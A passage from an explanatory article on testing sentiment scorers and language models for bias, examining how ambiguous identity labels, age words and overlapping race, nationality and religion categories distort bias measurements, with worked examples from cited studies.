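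Finally, BERT's preference for one sentence over another reflects their relative probability, not their sentiment. BERT may assign a fairly high probability to "Black people are arrogant" because its training text contains such claims, while a sentiment classifier would rate the sentence negative because of "arrogant", whatever the group. Companies that build a sentiment scorer on BERT also train it further, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this can change a model's biases. Their results show that a label's meaning can change the size and even the direction of a bias measurement, but they don't show how much a sentiment score would change.

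Zhou and colleagues also looked at static sense embeddings, which give each meaning of a word one fixed vector. In both systems they tested, "black" scored higher as a race than as a colour, at 4.64 against 1.64 in the first and 5.67 against 4.83 in the second. To imitate an ordinary word embedding, they averaged the vectors for all of a word's meanings. In the first system, this averaged vector scored 5.36, higher than either meaning alone. A weighted average of 4.64 and 1.64 can't exceed 4.64, so the mixture formula fails here. This may be partly because the average included other meanings of "black", but averaging vectors also isn't the same as averaging their scores.

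### Word association in Llama 3

More recently, *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared *base* and *aligned* versions of Llama 3, a family of language models that Meta released in 2024. Base models have only learned to predict text, while aligned models have had further training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Both versions first learned from the same text, so any difference between them comes from the later training.

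The experiment used explicit questions and association questions. In explicit questions, the model had to say how far it agreed with a statement, for example that "black" is more related to "grenade" and "white" to "walkman". In association questions, it was given the two objects and had to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. The word pairs covered weapons and harmless objects, negative and positive adjectives ("horrible", "joyful"), and words for guilt and innocence. Variations in order and phrasing brought the total to 9,232 prompts.

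For the 70B models, the larger of the two sizes in the study, the bias figure is the percentage of answers that linked "black" with the negative word:

| Question | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit question | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Association | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Further training seems to have made the model reject open stereotypes while making the association much stronger, but the rows have different neutral points. A model can reject every biased statement, so the ideal score on explicit questions is 0%. In the association task, it must assign the negative word to either "black" or "white", so a model with no preference would score 50%.

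The association figure also measures how consistently a model prefers one pairing, not how strongly. Sun and colleagues had the models always give their most probable answer, so a model that rated one pairing at 51% and the other at 49% on every prompt would score 100%. Some of the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% could therefore reflect a weak preference that became more consistent.

Two further versions of the association task are more informative about the words themselves. In one, the prompt first told the model to consider black and white purely as colours. The aligned model's figure was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction. In the other, first names replaced the colour words, such as "DeShawn" and "Jamel" for Black people and "Jake" and "Todd" for white people. The figure fell to 38.5%, below the neutral 50%, which means the model gave the negative word to the white person more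 often than not.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of *q*. If the names show the effect of race (38.5%) and the colour instruction shows the effect of colour (93.6%), the plain words (91.4%) fit a weight of

*q* = (93.6 − 91.4) / (93.6 − 38.5) ≈ 0.04

On this estimate, the aligned model treated "black" and "white" almost entirely as colours. The uncertainty ranges for 91.4% and 93.6% overlap, so *q* could be zero. The estimate assumes that names and race labels have the same effect, which is doubtful, because a name also suggests an individual, a gender and perhaps a social class. But *q* comes out small for any race figure well below 90%.

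Sun and colleagues then looked for the same thing inside the models. They used *activation patching*, which copies the values a model computes for a word in one text into its processing of another text, to see what changes. They asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and replaced its internal values for the placeholder with those recorded for "black" or "white" during the association task. They then subtracted the change in the probability of the answer "race" from the change in the probability of "color". A positive result means the copied values pushed the model towards colour.

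In the aligned model, the result was 0.188 for the plain association task and 0.189 with the instruction about colours. The two results followed almost the same pattern across the model's layers, with a correlation of 0.94. With first names, the result was −0.345, so the model could represent race when the text made it clear. In the base model, all the results were close to zero, which suggests that both meanings remained about equally available. A second method, which has the model describe its own internal values in words, produced 74% fewer descriptions related to race in the aligned model than in the base model.

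If the result occurs because the model treats "black" and "white" as colours, pushing it towards their racial meaning should change the result. Sun and colleagues copied in the values for the two words from the text "Race: black and white", and the association figure fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They also trained the model on 431 examples in which the words refer to race, which lowered the figure to about 42%. Both methods worked best when applied to the early layers.

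Most of this internal evidence comes from a different model, though. Sun and colleagues did the patching and the interventions on the 8B version of Llama 3, whose figure for explicit questions was 61.1%, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The smaller model therefore did not show the pattern that the study was meant to explain. The 431 training examples also covered more than word meaning. One target answer is that leaders of different races face different expectations because of societal bias, and a model trained on such answers may avoid stereotypes for that reason alone.

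### Race bias or colour associations?

Sun and colleagues think that the aligned model overlooks race when a text is ambiguous, so the safeguards it learned in training don't activate and it produces the stereotype. If they are right, the association task reveals a racial bias that explicit questions do not.

Colour associations are a simpler explanation for part of the result. English links black with mourning, dirt and evil, and white with cleanliness and innocence, and many guns are black. A model that treats the two words as colours could therefore give "horrible" and "rifle" to "black". The figure stayed above 90% when the model was instructed to think only of colours, which supports this explanation. A high figure can't show that the model associates these words with Black people if the task gives the same result when it is explicitly about colours.

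Both explanations hold that *q* is close to zero in the aligned model and predict that the figure will fall when something pushes the model towards race. They differ on what to call the remaining association. Sun and colleagues count an association as bias if a reader of the output could plausibly take it as racial. By that definition, an answer that pairs "black" with "guilty" is biased whatever happened inside the model. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but a tester of sentiment scores needs to know whether a text gets a lower score because it mentions Black people, and the association task is weak evidence about that.

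The colour explanation also has gaps. It doesn't explain why words for guilt, which have little to do with how objects look, show such a strong effect, unless the link between black and evil extends to them. Colour associations in text may also have a racial history that no experiment on a finished model can separate out. Sun and colleagues say that the origin of these associations is poorly understood. It would be useful to repeat the association task with "black person" and "white person", and with colours that rarely stand for a race, such as grey and cream. If grey attracted the negative words and "black person" did not, the colour explanation would be much stronger.

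Newer models offer a partial check. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether associations weaken when a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They used a task from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), which Sun and colleagues had also adapted. The model gets a list of words from two opposing categories and assigns each word to one of two groups. The score is the sum of the shares of stereotypical choices in the two categories, minus 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. If a model assigns all the office words to "Ben" and all the wedding words to "Julia", it scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

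Across fifteen stereotypes, reasoning cut the average score from 0.49 to 0.30. Nearly all of the drop came from OpenAI's models (0.41 to 0.13) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (0.59 to 0.18), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 hardly changed. The link between race and guilt weakened most. The link between skin tone (tested with terms such as "dark" and "light") and good or bad words weakened least, by no more than chance would produce. The stereotype about body weight, tested with words such as "fat" and "thin", weakened second least.

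Apsel and Jones suggest that "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" often describe things other than people, whereas "Black" and "White" next to words about guilt have few other readings. They also found no similar drop for words that tend to appear near positive or negative words, such as "cause", which often comes before "damage" or "illness". Reasoning therefore seems to weaken only the associations that a model treats as social.

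This fits the mixture formula, with reasoning acting mainly on the first term. It also counts against the idea that colour explains everything, because the link between race and guilt would not have dropped so much if these models had treated "Black" purely as a colour. However, Apsel and Jones proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and no experiment varied only the ambiguity of the words. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The safest conclusion is that *q* for the same word depends on the model, its training and whether it reasons first, so a tester can't apply one system's value to another.

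### Adding a noun

The most direct way to raise *q* is to put a noun for a person after the label. Researchers did this when they studied which words appear in the same sentences as mentions of each racial group in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They searched for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman" because "black" and "white" alone often don't refer to race. The average sentiment of the surrounding words was −0.148 for Black people, −0.114 for white people, −0.028 for Asian people and −0.024 for Hispanic people.

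A later audit of nine collections, including the Pile, also combined racial labels with nouns such as "man", "woman" and "people", but scored whole sentences. It found neutral or slightly positive averages for most groups, whereas the first audit found negative averages for all of them. In both audits, the phrases with "black" had the lowest average. This agreement is more convincing than it would be for the word alone, because black coffee, black holes and the black market can't have contributed to it.

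Adding a noun excludes uses of the word as a colour but can bring in crime reporting, because phrases like "black man" turn up in particular kinds of text. The Pile's auditors thought their averages might be negative because news reports often describe suspects in this way. The words most closely tied to the phrases for Black people included "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary", which suggests reports about police and protests. A search for "Black voters" or "Black-owned businesses" would have found text on other subjects.

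These audits describe text rather than scorers, but the same thing can happen in a sentiment test. A scorer trained on news may score "a black man" partly as if it were the opening of a crime report. Testers can reduce this risk by using several nouns that suit their material, such as "customer", "nurse" or "neighbour", and reporting results for each. The noun must also be the same for every group. "A black man" and "an Asian" differ in more than race, since only the first gives the person's sex. Even a matched pair isn't perfectly balanced, because writers seldom say "white person" when they could say "person".

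For nationality, "people" works better than a job title, because a "Japanese teacher" might be someone who teaches the language. Some nationalities have a separate noun for a person, such as "Swede", "Finn" or "Spaniard". English has no such noun in ordinary use for people from China or Japan, so a test that compares "Swedes" with "Japanese people" changes the wording as well as the nationality. "A person from Japan" works for every country, but it is longer and describes where someone comes from, which isn't always their nationality.

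Testers can check how much a label's other meaning affects scores by running a few sentences about objects or languages alongside those about people. Adding a noun to a template doesn't show this. They could compare "I bought a black jacket" with "I bought a white jacket", or "I am learning Norwegian" with "I am learning Peruvian Spanish". If the scorer gives matching sentences the same score, the other meaning can only shrink the measured gap between groups. If the scores differ, any sentence that leaves the meaning open will give a misleading gap. This check applies the logic of Zhou and colleagues' test set to sentiment scores.

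### Capital letters and other terms

Many US publications now capitalise "Black" when they mean race. A tester can easily do the same without changing the length of the sentence, but the capital is a weak signal of meaning, because customers who write reviews don't follow a newspaper's style guide and every word is capitalised at the start of a sentence. Some publications capitalise "Black" but not "white", so a tester who copies them will compare two labels that differ in capitalisation as well as in group. Capitals also can't distinguish a nationality from a language, because English capitalises both.

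Some systems convert text to lower case before processing it, which removes the signal that capitals provide. This can also create new ambiguities. "Polish", one of the 16 nationality words in Zhou and colleagues' test set, looks the same in lower case as the word for what people do to shoes. Before relying on capitals, a tester should check whether the scorer keeps them, for instance by scoring the same sentences with capitals and in lower case and comparing the results.

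"African American" avoids the colour word, and Czarnowska and colleagues used it as a group in their tests. But it also names a country, and it may not describe the same people as "Black" or have the same effect on a scorer. It also has no natural counterpart, since "European American" is rare outside research and official documents, and comparing "African American" with "white" reintroduces a colour word. First names, as used in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, also avoid colours, but they carry information about more than race.

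### Word lists that record meanings

Most lists of identity terms don't say which entries have another meaning, so testers have to notice it themselves. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) tried to fix this with TIDAL, a Google Research list of 15,123 English terms for race, nationality and ethnicity, religion, and gender and sexual orientation. Each entry can record the group a term refers to, whether it is neutral or insulting, and whether it has a common meaning unrelated to identity. For example, "trans" is marked as having another meaning, but "trans folks" is not. About two thirds of the entries combine a label with a noun for people in this way.

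Someone writing templates can quickly check each label against such a list and, if the label has another meaning, use one of the listed combinations instead. The list covers only three areas, so it does not help with ambiguous words for age or disability.

It is harder to use the list on text that other people have written, because knowing that "black" has two meanings doesn't reveal which one a customer had in mind. Klu and Sethi built a tool that searches for the listed terms and can filter out probable colours and objects by checking whether the term describes a person. They tested it on online comments in which people had already marked mentions of identity. For race, nationality and ethnicity, the results were:

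| Method | False matches | Missed mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the main terms | 4,079 | 32 |
| Same, but keep only terms that describe a person | 2,764 | 586 |

The filter removed about a third of the false matches but increased the missed mentions 18-fold. One likely cause is that people often refer to groups without a noun for a person, as in "the black vote" or "white neighbourhoods". Klu and Sethi concluded that simple matching was more practical because it needs few resources. They also noticed errors in the human labels, so some of the "false" matches may have been correct.

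In a bias test, false matches add sentences about colours to the sample, which lowers *q*. Missed mentions don't change *q*, but they remove certain kinds of sentence, and if those sentences are angrier than the rest, the sample will make the scorer look better than it is. With a few hundred sentences, a tester can avoid both mistakes by using simple matching and then reading every match. With millions, it is better to read a random sample from each group, estimate the share of matches that refer to people, and publish that share with the score gap.

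## Age words

Like colours and nationalities, age words have second meanings. An "old friend" may be 25, an "old boss" is usually a former one, and a "young company" is a new one, whatever the age of its staff. Age is also continuous, so any cutoff between "young" and "old" is a choice that depends on the subject. For example, 36 is old for a footballer but young for a president. Many age words also express praise or blame, which can change a sentiment score regardless of any age bias in the system.

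*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* includes an age version of its word-sorting task, with 16 words to label "old" or "young". The printed answer labels all eight pleasant words, such as "laughter", "young" and all eight unpleasant words, such as "agony", "old". The prompt doesn't mention people, so we can't tell how much each meaning of "old" contributed to the answer, as with "black" in a bare list.

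### Where "old" begins

Published tests set different age boundaries. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024), a list of identity terms for use in many languages, sorts stated ages such as "40-year-old" into groups. *DebFilter* (2026) defines age groups for correcting bias in generated images. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had language models write campaign messages for four age groups. Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, asked models to rate photographs from the viewpoint of people in three age groups.

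| Source | Group at 35 | Group at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* | young | middle-aged |
| *DebFilter* | middle-aged | middle-aged and elderly |
| Islam | early working age | late working age |
| Ridoy and colleagues | middle adult | older adult |

The boundaries are sometimes inconsistent even within one source. The groups in *DebFilter* run from 31 to 60 and from 60 upwards, so a 60-year-old belongs to both. The multilingual list classifies "sixty-something" as middle-aged but "65-year-old" as old. Two testers can therefore both report a gap between "middle-aged" and "old" people after comparing different ages.

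Comparatives such as "older" avoid a fixed boundary but don't specify which ages are being compared. *BiasLab* (2026) presented ten language models with the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and with the reverse claim. Nine leaned towards older workers, mostly weakly. This result could mean the models favour experienced 45-year-olds over school leavers, or 68-year-olds over 40-year-olds.

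### "Old" and "young" in fifteen sentiment tools

*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) tested fifteen tools that were popular at the time. Some added up ratings from a list of words, some had learned from labelled text, and some did both. All fifteen classified sentences as negative, neutral or positive.

Díaz and colleagues sampled sentences containing "old" from a community of older bloggers, whose site held 4,151 posts and 64,283 comments. They dropped sentences in which the word described a thing ("old movie") or merely gave an age ("the 32-year-old"), as well as those that already mentioned youth or had complicated grammar, which left 121 sentences. They replaced "old", "older" and "oldest" with "young", "younger" and "youngest", and ran both versions through every tool, which gave 3,630 results.

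Their best-known finding is that the tools were 66% more likely to score a sentence as positive when it said "young". That figure is easy to misread. It describes the ratio of positive to neutral results, not the share of positive results. And because their statistical model lets the effect vary with the kind of tool, it applies only to tools based on word lists and checked against text from outside social media. The published estimates imply these shares of positive results for tools checked against such text:

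| Kind of tool | "Old" sentences | "Young" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Based on a word list | 31% | 44% |
| Trained on labelled text | 40% | 39% |

The swap raised the share by 13 percentage points for one kind of tool and barely changed it, on average, for the other. It had no clear effect on negative results. Individually, only four of the fifteen tools were significantly more likely to rate the "young" version positive, and three of those four used word lists.

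The cause may simply be the word lists. Swapping one word usually changes the score of a tool that relies on a word list only if the list rates the two words differently, so a tester can look up "old" and "young" and predict the result. If "old" is rated slightly negative, perhaps because it can describe worn-out goods, every sentence that calls a person old loses the same amount. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a sentence about an "old guy" standing a few feet from the tide line, which scored less positively than the same sentence about a "young guy".

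Some of the other swaps are less convincing. "Old age is worth waiting for" is an encouraging sentence, but "Young age is worth waiting for" hardly means anything. Díaz and colleagues also ran 558 sentences they wrote themselves and found similar results, so odd swaps are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

They then looked at wording that doesn't mention age. They used word embeddings to shift each of 500 common adjectives towards "old" or "young". In one set of embeddings, "stubborn" became "obstinate" when shifted towards "old" and "courageous" when shifted towards "young". As a control, they used the nearest word to the original, which here was also "obstinate". They put all the words into three templates, including one about a person who "wrote an amazing novel".

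Compared with the control words, the tools were 0.91 times as likely to give a positive score for the "old" adjectives and 1.09 times as likely for the "young" ones. The ratio of the second figure to the first is about 1.2, compared with 1.66 for the explicit words. The explicit words seem to matter more, though the two ratios come from different sentences. The experiment shows that the embeddings put more flattering words near "young", but it is poor evidence that the scorers treat older people unfairly, because a scorer should rate a courageous man above an obstinate one.

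Díaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on more than a million tweets, with and without the 13,781 that contained "old" or "young". Removing those tweets cut the average gap in the probability of "positive" from 0.067 to 0.006. They concluded that the bias came from the labels on those tweets. Many of the tweets must have been about things rather than people, but a classifier trained on 1,550 tweets with phrases about people, such as "young man", behaved much like one trained on all 13,781.

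The repair was almost certain to work, because this classifier only counts words and gives no weight to words absent from its training data. Removing both words from the sentiment examples may achieve much less with a scorer built on a pre-trained language model, which has already learned them from a vast amount of other text.

### Age words that praise or criticise

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) lists 81 words for "old", including the compliments "sage" and "venerable" and the unflattering "geezer", "crone" and "curmudgeon". The multilingual list mentioned above includes "spry" and "young-at-heart" as words for old people. Both are praise, but they imply that most people of that age are frail or dull, and "spry" has no natural counterpart for a 20-year-old.

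Pairing the words doesn't solve the problem. Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, published 22 age pairs for locating age in text embeddings. He did not design them for sentiment tests, but researchers often borrow such lists. Only a few pairs, such as "old man" and "young man", differ in little except age. Others differ in sentiment even in sentences that don't mention anyone's age. The last column of this table is a judgement from ordinary English usage, not a measurement:

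| Pair | What else changes | Example | Better-sounding word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ancient – modern | how up to date something is | The hotel has {X} plumbing. | modern |
| mature – immature | judgement | It was a very {X} reply. | mature |
| veteran – novice | experience | Our guide was a {X}. | veteran |
| senior – junior | rank | A {X} manager called me back. | senior, slightly |
| elderly – youthful | energy | The band has a rather {X} sound. | youthful |
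| retiree – student | work and income | The flat suits a {X}. | neither |

"Immature" is a criticism at any age, and "veteran" can describe a 30-year-old. The family pairs on the list have a different fault. They don't establish which person is older, since one man can be a grandfather at 45 while another is still a grandson at 50. "Centenarian" and "infant" differ in age, but few templates suit both because an infant can't write a complaint or lead a walking tour.

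These differences don't reliably cancel out. Suppose a scorer has no age bias but rates "mature" 0.30 above "immature", "veteran" 0.10 above "novice" and "ancient" 0.15 below "modern". The average over the three pairs is +0.08, so the tester reports that the scorer rates older people higher. Without "mature" and "immature", the average is −0.025, and the tester reports the opposite. Before using a pair, a tester can score it in sentences like those in the table. If the two words get different scores there, the pair can't measure age bias.

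### When equal scores are the wrong answer

Even a neutral label can change what a sentence means. Kardkovács and colleagues had a language model write the sentences. They used the age groups "teenagers", "middle-aged" and "elderly", which leave out everyone between 20 and about 40. Their appendix shows three age pairs that more than one scorer failed.

In the first version, a teenager "despite his age" keeps strictly to the traditional rituals and routines he has followed all his life. The second replaces the teenager with a middle-aged man. "Despite" makes sense for the teenager because people expect the young to drop old customs, but it's hard to see what the middle-aged man's age should have prevented. "All his life" also means some 50 years instead of 15, so the same behavior reads as a settled habit, or perhaps a rut, rather than a charming oddity.

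The second pair describes a couple sipping tea on a porch to classic music, in a scene "reminiscent of a bygone era". The sentence is nostalgic and a little sad when the couple is elderly, but quirky when they are teenagers.

In the third, an elderly man on a European tour has "a new lease on life" and feels rejuvenated by the history and culture around him, which is plainly good news. Applied to a teenager, the same words suggest an earlier illness or a very unhappy childhood. The swap also added a grammatical mistake, as the printed version reads "the teenager man".

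A fair reader might well score the two versions of these sentences differently, and that difference adds to the observed gap, as it does when a scorer rates a language model's writing. If fair readers give the European tour sentence 0.80 with the elderly man and 0.55 with the teenager, a perfect scorer has a gap of 0.25. Kardkovács and colleagues count any gap above 0.2 as a failure, so the perfect scorer fails, while a scorer that doesn't register the hint of past trouble and gives both versions 0.80 passes.

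In one study of 14 sentiment models, the failure rate on age-word swaps ranged from 2.3% to 23.2%, with an average of 11%. Some of those failures may be real bias, but nobody can tell how many without knowing the correct score for each version of a sentence. Two of the researchers checked the sentences by hand and removed 635 invalid cases, but pairs whose correct scores may differ remained among their examples. A better check is to show each version to a different group of readers, without telling them about the swap, and ask how positive it is. The tester can then drop pairs on which the groups disagree, or keep them and compare the model's scores with the readers' ratings instead of comparing the two versions with each other.

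Generated sentences may be especially likely to make sense for only one age group. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, analysed 594 short stories by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1. The stories often treated older characters' confidence and achievements as remarkable for their age, as in the sentence quoted in the title. "Despite" would no longer make sense if that sentence described a 25-year-old. The sentence is also both positive and patronising, which a sentiment score can't show.

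### Stated ages, life stages and birth cohorts

"A 72-year-old" has an exact meaning, and the same grammar works for every adult age. Instead of comparing only two groups, a tester can score "The customer is a 30-year-old", repeat the sentence for 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and see where any drop in score occurs. But people rarely state ages in reviews, while news reports routinely do, often for victims and suspects, so the wording may bring in associations with bad news. A scorer that splits words at hyphens will also find "old" in "30-year-old", which affects every age equally but distorts a comparison with the no-attribute baseline.

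Stating an exact age doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to small differences in age. When Ridoy and colleagues had 17 recent models rate 900 photographs, 16 gave lower average ratings from an older person's viewpoint than from a young person's. Among photographs with different ratings for young and old, the middle-aged rating equalled the young one 39% of the time and lay strictly between the two only 19% of the time. Ridoy and colleagues describe this as a step at 60, but their prompts covered only three age bands (18–29, 30–59 and 60 or over), so the step could lie elsewhere.

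Five of the models showed much the same pattern when given the ages 24, 45 and 67 instead of age bands. Most of the pattern disappeared when the age was given in a short interview ("How old are you?"). The wording around a number can therefore matter as much as the number. This evidence is indirect because the models were rating pictures from an assigned viewpoint, not scoring text about people.

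Life-stage words such as "teenager", "student" and "pensioner" are far more common in ordinary writing, and "teenager" has clear limits. But most of them also describe work, income or family, so a tester who finds a low score for "retiree" can't tell whether it was caused by age or by having left work. In a further test by Ridoy and colleagues, "a retired person", with no age given, shifted ratings on largely the same photographs as "60 years old or older". Adding a range, as Islam did with "Senior (65+)", makes the age boundary clear but doesn't separate the effect of age from the word's other meanings. Islam's models wrote warmer and more traditional messages for seniors and more assertive ones for young people, and either the word or the age range could be responsible.

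The birth years covered by "boomer" and "millennial" are fairly well known, but the ages covered change every year. Boomers, usually defined as people born from 1946 to 1964, are between 62 and 80 at the end of 2026. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* nevertheless lists "boomer" and "millennial" together as words for the middle-aged. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) avoids this problem by giving an age with each label: Boomer (62), Millennial (35) and Gen Z (23).

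Cohort labels such as "boomer" and "millennial" imply an age but also carry other associations. "Boomer" is often an insult for someone out of touch. For years, articles used "millennial" to describe spoiled young people, who are now approaching or past 40. A scorer trained on those articles may still treat the word as a label for the young. Cohort labels are worth testing if customers use them, but their results should stay separate from those for stated ages.

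## Overlapping categories of race, nationality and religion

The groups listed for one sensitive attribute should not overlap, and they should all be of the same kind. Age groups sometimes overlap by accident, as when a 60-year-old counts as both middle-aged and elderly, and a tester can fix that by moving a boundary. Lists for race, nationality and religion are harder to fix because many of the labels describe the same people in different ways.

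### Published lists that break the rules

In 2020, OpenAI tested its language model GPT-3 for racial bias with six labels: "Asian", "Black", "Indian", "Latinx", "Middle Eastern" and "White". "Black" and "White" are colour words, "Asian" and "Middle Eastern" refer to regions, "Indian" is usually a nationality, and "Latinx", a gender-neutral form of "Latino", refers to origins in Latin America. Indians are also Asians, most of the Middle East is in Asia, and a Latin American can be of any race.

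*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) used a longer list for models up to GPT-3's size. It split "Asian" into "East Asian" and "South Asian", which removed the overlap with "Indian". But it listed "Hispanic" as a race beside "Black" and "White", although many Hispanic people are also Black or white. Czarnowska and colleagues did the same.

Other lists put labels under the wrong attribute. *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (Mun, Vianna and colleagues, 2023) includes a long list of identity terms that places "Middle Eastern", "European" and "African" under nationality, next to "Indian" and "Mexican". It places "Hispanic", "Arabs" and "American Indians" under race and ethnicity. "Italian" is in the row for nationality, but "Italians" is in the row for countries.

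These overlaps do little harm in the study, which compared how people and language models reply to hateful posts. Mun and colleagues allowed them on purpose, and a post about Mexicans can sensibly count under both nationality and ethnicity. The overlaps would become a problem if someone used the list for a sentiment test and reported a gap between "Mexican" and "Hispanic" people.

Some bias tests still use overlapping lists of groups. *From Minds to Models* (2026) measured the sentiment of answers from three GPT models to 14 questions, each reworded for eight racial groups. Two of the eight are "Indigenous American" and "Native American", which in the United States usually mean the same people. An average over all eight groups therefore gives these people a weight of one quarter instead of one seventh. But the duplicate helps in judging other gaps, because any gap between the two labels must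 come from wording or chance. A gap of the same size between two other groups is thus weak evidence of bias.

### "Indian", "Asian", "Arab" and "Jewish"

Some labels are a problem on almost any list because they name more than one group. "Indian" can mean a citizen of India, someone of Indian descent who has never been there, or, in the United States, a member of one of the continent's indigenous peoples. Adding a word helps, but the order matters, since "Indian American" and "American Indian" name different groups. A scorer that only counts words will give the two phrases the same score.

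"Asian" covers more than half of the world's people, and its everyday meaning depends on the country. In Britain it usually suggests someone with family from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while in the United States it more often suggests someone with family from China, Korea or Japan. The same test sentence can therefore refer to different groups in British and American reviews.

"Arab" mainly describes language and ethnicity, but people often use it as if it meant "Muslim" or "Middle Eastern". Most Muslims are not Arabs, millions of Arabs are Christians, and most Iranians and Turks are Middle Eastern without being Arab. If a sentiment scorer gives "Arab" a low score, the tester can't tell whether the score reflects ethnicity, religion or region.

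"Jewish" names both a religion and a people. A Jewish person may be an atheist, so replacing "Jewish" with "atheist" in a test of religious bias may not change the person described. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field et al., 2021) notes that the US census does not treat "Jewish" as a race, but that some research on language technology treats antisemitism as a form of racism.

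Language models also mix these attributes, so OpenAI's test of GPT-3 on religion was partly a test on race and nationality. OpenAI had the model continue openings such as "Christians are" and looked for the words most typical of each religion. The top ten for Judaism included "Race", "Whites", "Blacks" and "Arabs". For Buddhism they included "Myanmar" and "Japanese", and for Hinduism "Kashmir" and "Pakistani".

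Race labels also produced words for nationalities. The study with the longer list reports one typical word for each race from each of eight models. For "Middle Eastern", seven of the eight words named a national or similar group, such as "Lebanese" or "Iranian", and for "Hispanic" six did. None of the words for "Black" did, and those for "White" included "Supremacist" and "Privileged". So changing the label changed the subject of the text as well as the group. Some labels produced text about particular countries and others produced text about racism, and these two kinds of text can easily differ in sentiment.

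### The GPT-3 race test

OpenAI's race test used three openings: "The {race} man was very", the same phrase with "woman", and one that led into how people would describe a person of that race. For each label, GPT-3 generated 800 continuations of each opening, or 2,400 texts in total. OpenAI picked out the words that appeared disproportionately often with each race and looked up their sentiment in SentiWordNet, a dictionary of positive and negative ratings. The scale ran from −100 to 100, with "wonderfulness" at 100, "chalet" at 0 and "horrid" at −87.5.

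OpenAI repeated this for seven sizes of the model. "Asian" had consistently high sentiment and ranked first in three of them, while "Black" ranked last in five. The differences were slightly smaller in the larger models.

OpenAI itself pointed out two limits. The openings made the model write about race, so the results don't show how it writes when race isn't the subject. And a text about slavery contains many negative words even if it is sympathetic to enslaved people, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean hostility.

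The overlapping list adds another problem, because the method keeps only words that are typical of one race compared with the others. In an invented example, "polite" appears in 60 of every 1,000 texts about Asian people, 60 about Indian people and 20 about each of the other four groups, and a word counts as typical of a group if it appears at more than twice the average rate. With all six groups, the average is 33.3, so the rate for "Asian" is only 1.8 times the average and "polite" doesn't count. If the tester removes "Indian" from the list, the average falls to 28, the ratio rises to 2.1, and "polite" now raises the score for "Asian", even though the model's texts about Asian people haven't changed.

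The ranking also gives some people two places, including Indians and Black Latin Americans, although a ranking implies that each person has only one. If "Asian" comes first and "Indian" fourth, it is unclear what to conclude about how the model writes about Indians.

This objection applies less to the low rank of "Black", a label that overlaps much less with the others than "Indian" does. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), another early test, supports that rank. It used the same dictionary with only three groups, Asian, Black and white, and averaged the ratings of all the words in the text instead of only the typical ones. Texts about Black people again had the most negative words, while texts about Asian and white people had similar results. The evidence that "Asian" ranks first is therefore weaker than the evidence that "Black" ranks last. However,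 *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which tested a model called Gopher, found low scores for "White" as well.

The Gopher test also shows how one finding can appear under two attributes. Scores for countries fell into two clusters, and every Middle Eastern country in the test was in the lower one. If a tester also found a low score for "Middle Eastern" on a list of races, the two results may have the same cause, so they should not count as independent evidence of bias on nationality and race.

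All these models are now several generations old, so their rankings are weak evidence about the models companies use at the end of 2026. An overlapping list of identity terms would still distort this kind of ranking, because its effect doesn't depend on the model.

### Double counting in real text

Overlap causes a different error when testers collect real sentences and sort them by the groups they name. A sentence such as "The Hispanic and white families on our street both complained" belongs in both samples. Suppose a share *p* of each group's sentences names both groups. Let *a* be the average score of sentences that name only the first group, *b* the average for those that name only the second, and *m* the average for those that name both. The two observed averages are then:

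first group: (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *m*

second group: (1 − *p*) × *b* + *p* × *m*

The last term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when the tester subtracts one average from the other:

observed gap = (1 − *p*) × (*a* − *b*)

If sentences that name only one group average 0.60 for the first group and 0.40 for the second, the true gap is 0.20. With *p* = 0.25, the tester measures a gap of 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15. The score of the shared sentences doesn't affect this result. A tester who knows *p* can divide the observed gap by 1 − *p* to recover the true gap.

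However, this only works if the share is the same for both groups, and it rarely is when one group is much larger. Suppose 1,000 sentences name the first group, 200 name the second, and 100 of these name both. The shared sentences make up 10% of the first sample but 50% of the second, so they no longer cancel out:

| Shared sentences in each sample | Only first group | Only second group | Both groups | True gap | Observed gap |
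|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 25% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 25% and 25% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 10% and 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 10% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the scorer treats the groups identically, but the tester still finds a gap of 0.12. Sentences that name two groups are often about conflict or discrimination, so a low score for them is realistic. These sentences lower the smaller group's average more.

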